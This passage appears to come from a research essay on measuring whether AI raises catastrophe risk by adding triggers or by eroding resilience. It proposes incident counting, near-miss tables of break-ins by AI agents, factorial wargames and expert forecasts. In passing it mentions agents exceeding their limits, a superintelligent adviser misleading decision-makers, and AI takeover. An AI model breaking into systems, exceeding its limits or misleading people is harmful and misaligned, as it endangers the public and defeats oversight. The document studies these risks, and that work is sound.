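More frequent updates are possible, since the Joint Research Centre publishes a separate index of the severity of ongoing crises every month. But updating every indicator that often would waste money, because yearly figures are good enough for things that change slowly, such as hospital beds and literacy. Attack rates and the abilities of new models need checking every few months. Decision time may stay the same for years and then change within weeks when a military command installs new software, so the best time to repeat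 a timed exercise is right after each major installation.

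## Study designs that could show which pathway dominates

Researchers who study floods, storms and droughts have already had to separate triggers from vulnerability. They wanted to know why losses from extreme weather have grown for decades. The cause could be more dangerous weather, more people in its path or societies that coped badly.

### Dividing losses by exposure

Formetta and Feyen (2019), in *Empirical evidence of declining global vulnerability to climate-related hazards*, used a database of 16,412 events from 1980 to 2016 that belongs to the insurer Munich Re. The number of reported events rose by about 17 a year, and the damage by $2.6 billion a year. Formetta and Feyen then calculated two rates:

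mortality rate = deaths / people exposed

loss rate = money lost / economic output exposed

The database gives only the centre of each event, so the researchers drew a circle around it and used maps to estimate the population and output inside. They tried four radii, from 50 to 400 kilometres. Between the 1980s and 2007–2016, the mortality rate fell by a factor of about 6.5 and the loss rate by a factor of nearly 5. Both rates fell at every radius. Total losses had grown even though people had become much less vulnerable.

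However, the rates don't control for the strength of the event. If recent records include more small floods that nobody would have reported in 1980, the typical mortality rate falls even if no town is better protected.

For AI, researchers could divide the hours of treatment lost in a software failure by the number of hospitals running that software. If total losses rose but losses per hospital stayed flat, AI would be causing more failures or reaching more hospitals. Higher losses per hospital in failures of similar severity would mean hospitals were coping worse.

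### Two disasters in the same place

Kreibich, Van Loon and colleagues (2022), in *The challenge of unprecedented floods and droughts in risk management*, accounted for event strength by comparing 26 pairs of floods and 19 pairs of droughts. The two events in each pair occurred in the same area, on average 16 years apart. For each pair, experts scored the change in hazard, exposure, vulnerability and impact from −2 (a large decrease) to +2 (a large increase).

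Vulnerability fell in 80 percent of the pairs of disasters, usually because people had learned from the first one. For floods, the change in impact correlated with changes in hazard (0.64), vulnerability (0.60) and exposure (0.55), so no factor clearly dominated. For droughts, only hazard and exposure correlated significantly with impact.

In seven pairs the second event was much more hazardous than the first, and the impact rose in six of them. In Malmö, Sweden, a cloudburst in 2014 overwhelmed the sewers and did €66 million of damage, compared with €6 million from a weaker one a few years earlier. Levees, reservoirs and sewers fail when an event exceeds the size they were designed for, which is much like the threshold R in the model of shocks. In two pairs, preparation reduced the damage even though the second event was somewhat stronger. Barcelona spent about €136 million on flood works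 after 1995, and a stronger storm in 2018 did €3.5 million of damage, compared with €33.6 million from the earlier one.

These results give the trigger view some support, because lower vulnerability rarely made up for an event far outside local experience. But Kreibich and colleagues could not measure each factor's separate contribution. Hazard was the only factor that changed in two pairs, and vulnerability was the only one that changed in three.

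Researchers could pair software outages in the same way, comparing a hospital's recovery from similar failures before and after it adopted AI. They would also need to track hospitals that had not adopted it, because other changes over the same period could affect recovery. Suppose, for example, that recovery time rises from 10 hours to 14 in hospitals that adopted AI and falls from 10 to 9 in those that didn't. AI would then seem to have added five hours, which is evidence of erosion. If recovery time changed equally in both groups, erosion would look less likely, at least in hospitals. Neither result would tell researchers much about an attack on power grids across three continents, because a system can cope with familiar shocks and fail in a bigger one, as Malmö's sewers did.

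### Counting AI incidents

Incident counts give a rough measure of the trigger rate. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) cites Stanford's AI Index, which recorded 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. Most counts depend on news reports, so they also rise when journalists become more interested in AI. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) says that a raw count combines how readily people report incidents, how widely they use AI, and how often each use does harm.

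Self-driving cars offer a rare chance to check media-based incident counts, because California requires companies to report every collision within ten days. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared those reports with the AI Incident Database, which relies on the media. Between January 2019 and February 2025, the two monthly series had a correlation of only 0.12. The researchers also used each series to sort months into phases such as "rapid expansion". The two series gave the same phase for 15 percent of months, compared with about 10 percent expected by chance.

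Other biases directly affect the comparison between triggers and erosion. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, warns that incident records favour sudden, alarming events and miss harm that builds up slowly. A database could therefore make the trigger view look right even if most of the damage were gradual. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) points out that companies that look harder for misuse find more of it. Some entries involve no harm. The OECD's list of AI incidents, for example, includes a case in which an automatic system safely landed a plane that had lost cabin pressure, according to OECD's *First Real-World Use of AI Autoland System Safely Lands Plane After Emergency* (2025).

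Mengesha and colleagues suggest estimating use and harm separately and comparing their trends. If harm doubles while use triples, each use has become a third less harmful, but the world can still face twice as many triggers. The comparison therefore helps to show whether AI products are getting safer, but not whether the trigger rate is falling.

Researchers could correct for unreported incidents with a method that ecologists use to count fish. Suppose journalists find 60 serious break-ins by AI agents, company records reveal 40, and 12 appear on both lists. Journalists found 12 of the 40 in the company records, or 30 percent. If they found the same share of all break-ins, the total is 60 divided by 0.3, or 200. The two lists have to be independent. If journalists mostly learn of incidents from companies, the overlap will be too large and the estimate too low.

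A large rise in the corrected total would support the claim that AI adds triggers, but it would show that this is the main danger only if the chance of escalation had risen by a smaller factor. The count also contains no takeovers or engineered pandemics, and a trend in small break-ins predicts such events only if the ratio of large shocks to small ones stays the same.

### How far each incident got

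Researchers can use near misses to study escalation without a catastrophe. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, has used them since 1979. Its staff estimate the chance that each serious fault at a nuclear plant, combined with other failures, would have severely damaged the reactor core. Faults with a chance of at least about one in a million count as "precursors". *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) lists 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024. Two of them account for about 65 percent of the total risk, so the number of precursors alone would have been a poor measure of the danger.

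An AI version would record how far each incident got and which check stopped it. The table uses invented numbers for break-ins by AI agents.

| Stage reached | First year | If triggers double | If one check weakens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent breaks into an organization | 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| It reaches an essential system | 100 | 200 | 200 |
| A service stops | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| The failure spreads to other organizations | 1 | 2 | 2 |

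The last two columns have the same number of failures that spread, but for different reasons. In one, AI has doubled the triggers and every check works as before. In the other, resilience has eroded, so the share of break-ins that reach an essential system has risen from 10 to 20 percent. To attribute this erosion to AI, researchers would have to show that the check weakened more in organizations that relied on AI.

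Recording which check stopped each incident would also show what safety depends on. In the incident at the UK AI Security Institute, a sceptical maintainer and a careful member of the public stopped the worst attempts. If alert individuals, rather than technical barriers, stopped a growing share of incidents, the system would be more fragile than it appeared from its record.

Current records lack the data needed for such a table. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) reviewed published reports of agents exceeding their limits and found that they describe the attempt that succeeded, but not how many attempts the barriers had blocked. The OECD monitor's entry on *Chinese AI Firms Expose U.S. Military Movements During Iran Conflict* lists the industry, the people affected and the type of harm, but not how far the event got or what limited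 it. Governments could require this information, and *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) already judges countries' reporting systems partly on whether they cover near misses.

Better reporting creates a different bias. If companies start to record thousands of trivial break-ins, a smaller share of recorded break-ins will appear to escalate, and society will look more resilient than before. Analysts could avoid most of this bias by measuring escalation from a stage that victims nearly always notice, such as a service stopping.

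The final stages are the hardest to estimate. Nuclear engineers can estimate what would have happened next because they know every pump and valve in the plant. Nobody has a similar plan of a society, so researchers would have to use their judgement to estimate how likely a regional blackout is to lead to 800 million deaths. Even if today's checks stop today's agents, we still wouldn't know whether they would stop a much more capable one.

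### A wargame with eight conditions

For military crises, researchers can create the triggers themselves in wargames. A single game can influence policy, but it can't isolate a cause. European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025) describes a 1983 American game, Proud Prophet, that ended in a simulated nuclear exchange and helped turn US policy away from the idea that leaders could control nuclear escalation. Researchers can isolate causes better by changing one condition at a time. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) had AI players lead two nuclear-armed countries through a border crisis. The players avoided war, and they avoided it again when the researchers gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons. However, changing one condition at a time would miss a condition that is dangerous only in combination with another, such as new weapons combined with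 a short deadline.

A *factorial* experiment tests every combination of the factors it varies. Researchers would randomly assign each team of players a real or false report of an attack, an AI adviser or none, and a long or short time to decide, which makes eight conditions. The short deadline should limit the players' actual thinking time, unlike the deadlines in Payne's games between AI models. Experienced people will take part in such trials. For *Algorithmic Stability*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) ran randomized crisis games in 2023 with players who had at least ten years of national security experience, and varied what the players knew about a rival's AI.

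Suppose that after a false report, these shares of teams order a strike:

| | Long deadline | Short deadline |
|---|---|---|
| No AI adviser | 5% | 10% |
| AI adviser | 8% | 25% |

Comparing the rows gives the effect of AI advice, which is 3 percentage points with a long deadline and 15 with a short one, or 9 on average. Comparing the columns gives the effect of the deadline, which averages 11 points. The interaction is the difference between the two effects of advice, 15 minus 3, or 12 points.

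Part of this interaction arises because the two effects multiply. With a long deadline, AI advice makes a strike 1.6 times as likely. If it did the same with a short deadline, 16 percent of teams would strike. The rate is 9 points higher than that, which shows that a short deadline makes the advice itself more dangerous, perhaps because players have no time to check it.

Some teams need to receive a real report because an adviser that always recommended waiting would look perfect if every report were false. A good adviser should make teams respond more differently to real and false reports. If AI made teams less likely to strike after a false report without making them ignore real ones, it would add resilience.

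The game can't measure how often false reports occur, so researchers would have to combine its results with incident counts. Suppose AI triples the number of false reports that reach commanders. If it also moves commanders from the top left of the table to the bottom right, each report becomes five times as likely to lead to a strike, and erosion has the larger effect. If commanders keep their long deadlines, each report becomes only 1.6 times as likely to lead to a strike, and the extra triggers matter more. The design could rank the two effects, but only for this kind of crisis.

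With these figures, the experiment would also need about 220 teams in each of the four conditions, or nearly 900 in all, for an 80 percent chance of detecting the 12-point interaction. Including the teams with real reports would double that total. Giving each team several short scenarios would reduce the number of teams needed, although players might become suspicious after the first false report. Players also know that nobody will die, and researchers cannot give them a superintelligent adviser that is trying to mislead them.

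### Slower recovery as a warning

Some systems recover more slowly from small shocks as they approach a tipping point. Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues (2009) reviewed this effect in *Early-warning signals for critical transitions*, with examples from lakes, the climate and financial markets. In the Cascade Institute's picture of a ball in a basin, a shallower basin has gentler sides, so the ball rolls back more slowly after each push.

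In a simple model, a share k of any disturbance remains a week later. If k is 0.5, half the disturbance is gone after one week. If k rises to 0.9, that takes nearly seven weeks. Disturbances then pile up, and the system varies more:

variance = s² / (1 − k²)

Here s is the typical size of the weekly shocks. The variance roughly quadruples when k rises from 0.5 to 0.9, but it also quadruples if k stays the same and the shocks double in size. Larger swings in, say, hospital waiting times could therefore come from bigger triggers or weaker resilience. Recovery time distinguishes the two because in this model it depends only on k.

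If only the sectors that relied most on AI recovered more slowly, that would again point to erosion, while larger shocks would point to triggers if recovery were as fast as before.

These signals may fail for societies because they require long, regular records of a system that changes slowly, and a hospital may replace its software, staff and budget within a few years. People can also hide a weakness by drawing on reserves. A hospital that pays for overtime after every outage will recover quickly until it runs out of money or staff. Banks similarly seemed sound while they could still borrow from one another. Finally, an analyst who tests 100 unrelated indicators at the usual 5 percent level should expect about five false alarms if nothing is wrong.

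The method also can't predict the shock itself. A large enough shock overwhelms even a resilient system, and that system's recovery from earlier, smaller shocks would have looked normal. People who think AI endangers the world mainly by adding triggers expect this kind of event.

### What companies disclose

Annual reports might show growing dependence on AI before anything fails. *The AI Risk Observatory* (Jaworski and Sutton, 2026) used an AI model to classify passages in 9,821 annual reports from 1,362 companies listed in the UK. The share of reports that mentioned AI as a risk rose from 2.8 percent in 2020 to 41.2 percent in 2025. Only 4.3 percent of the 2025 reports described how the harm could happen and gave a concrete safeguard or target.

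This rise doesn't show a fifteenfold increase in danger. Companies may mention AI because investors expect it, and stay vague because details could expose them to lawsuits. In the energy sector, where a failure could affect everyone else, only 20 percent of the 2025 reports mentioned AI risk. Jaworski and Sutton can't tell whether energy companies use less AI, worry less about it, or just write less about it.

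The reports are even less useful for counting triggers. The AI model flagged passages about actual harm in only seven of the 9,821 reports, and Jaworski and Sutton found that four of those seven described a real incident. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which matched 1,901 AI incidents with American company filings, had to leave out privately held companies, including OpenAI, which was linked to more incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet.

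Supplier names are more promising. If every company had to name its AI suppliers, researchers could calculate how many essential services one supplier's failure would affect. At present, only 19 percent of reports name any. In 2025, 98 reports named Microsoft as an AI supplier, 47 Google, 42 Amazon and 38 OpenAI.

Regulators could also require companies to report how long they can operate without their AI systems and when they last tested this. If that time shrank year after year, the companies would be losing resilience. If it held steady while independent records showed more attacks, triggers would be the more likely problem. But a company can't usefully report how it would cope with something no one has imagined, and regulators couldn't use even a tested figure of 48 hours to predict how long it would last if the same failure also disabled its suppliers and the phone network.

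### Asking experts what would change

Of these methods, only forecasting can address an unprecedented event directly. Researchers could ask experts for the probability of a catastrophe if AI develops as they expect, then without its effect on triggers, without its effect on resilience, and without either. If an expert answered 4, 2, 3 and 1.5 percent, removing the extra triggers would cut the risk by 2 percentage points and removing the erosion of resilience would cut it by 1, so this expert holds the trigger view. These answers also fit the product model if AI doubles the trigger factor and raises the other factor by a third.

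Only the first version of the future will happen, so nobody can score the other three answers. Researchers could instead ask for forecasts under conditions that may occur. For example, they could ask for the chance of a week-long blackout affecting ten million people by 2028 if a company releases a model as good at hacking as Mythos Preview for anyone to download, and the chance if none does. They could then score the forecast whose condition came true. But a difference between the two forecasts wouldn't necessarily be an effect of the release. An expert might expect more blackouts after a release because companies are more likely to release such a model in a world that is generally careless about security.

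A better test is to have experts predict the results of the other studies before anyone runs them. People who hold the trigger view and people who hold the erosion view would each forecast how AI advice changes the share of teams that order a strike, or how much longer hospitals that rely on AI take to recover from an outage. Both sides should choose the questions on which their forecasts differ most, since a result that both expect can't favour either. If one side were right much more often, its estimates of catastrophe would deserve more weight. Its estimates for an AI takeover would deserve only a little more, because predicting how hospitals recover requires very different knowledge from predicting what a superintelligence could do.
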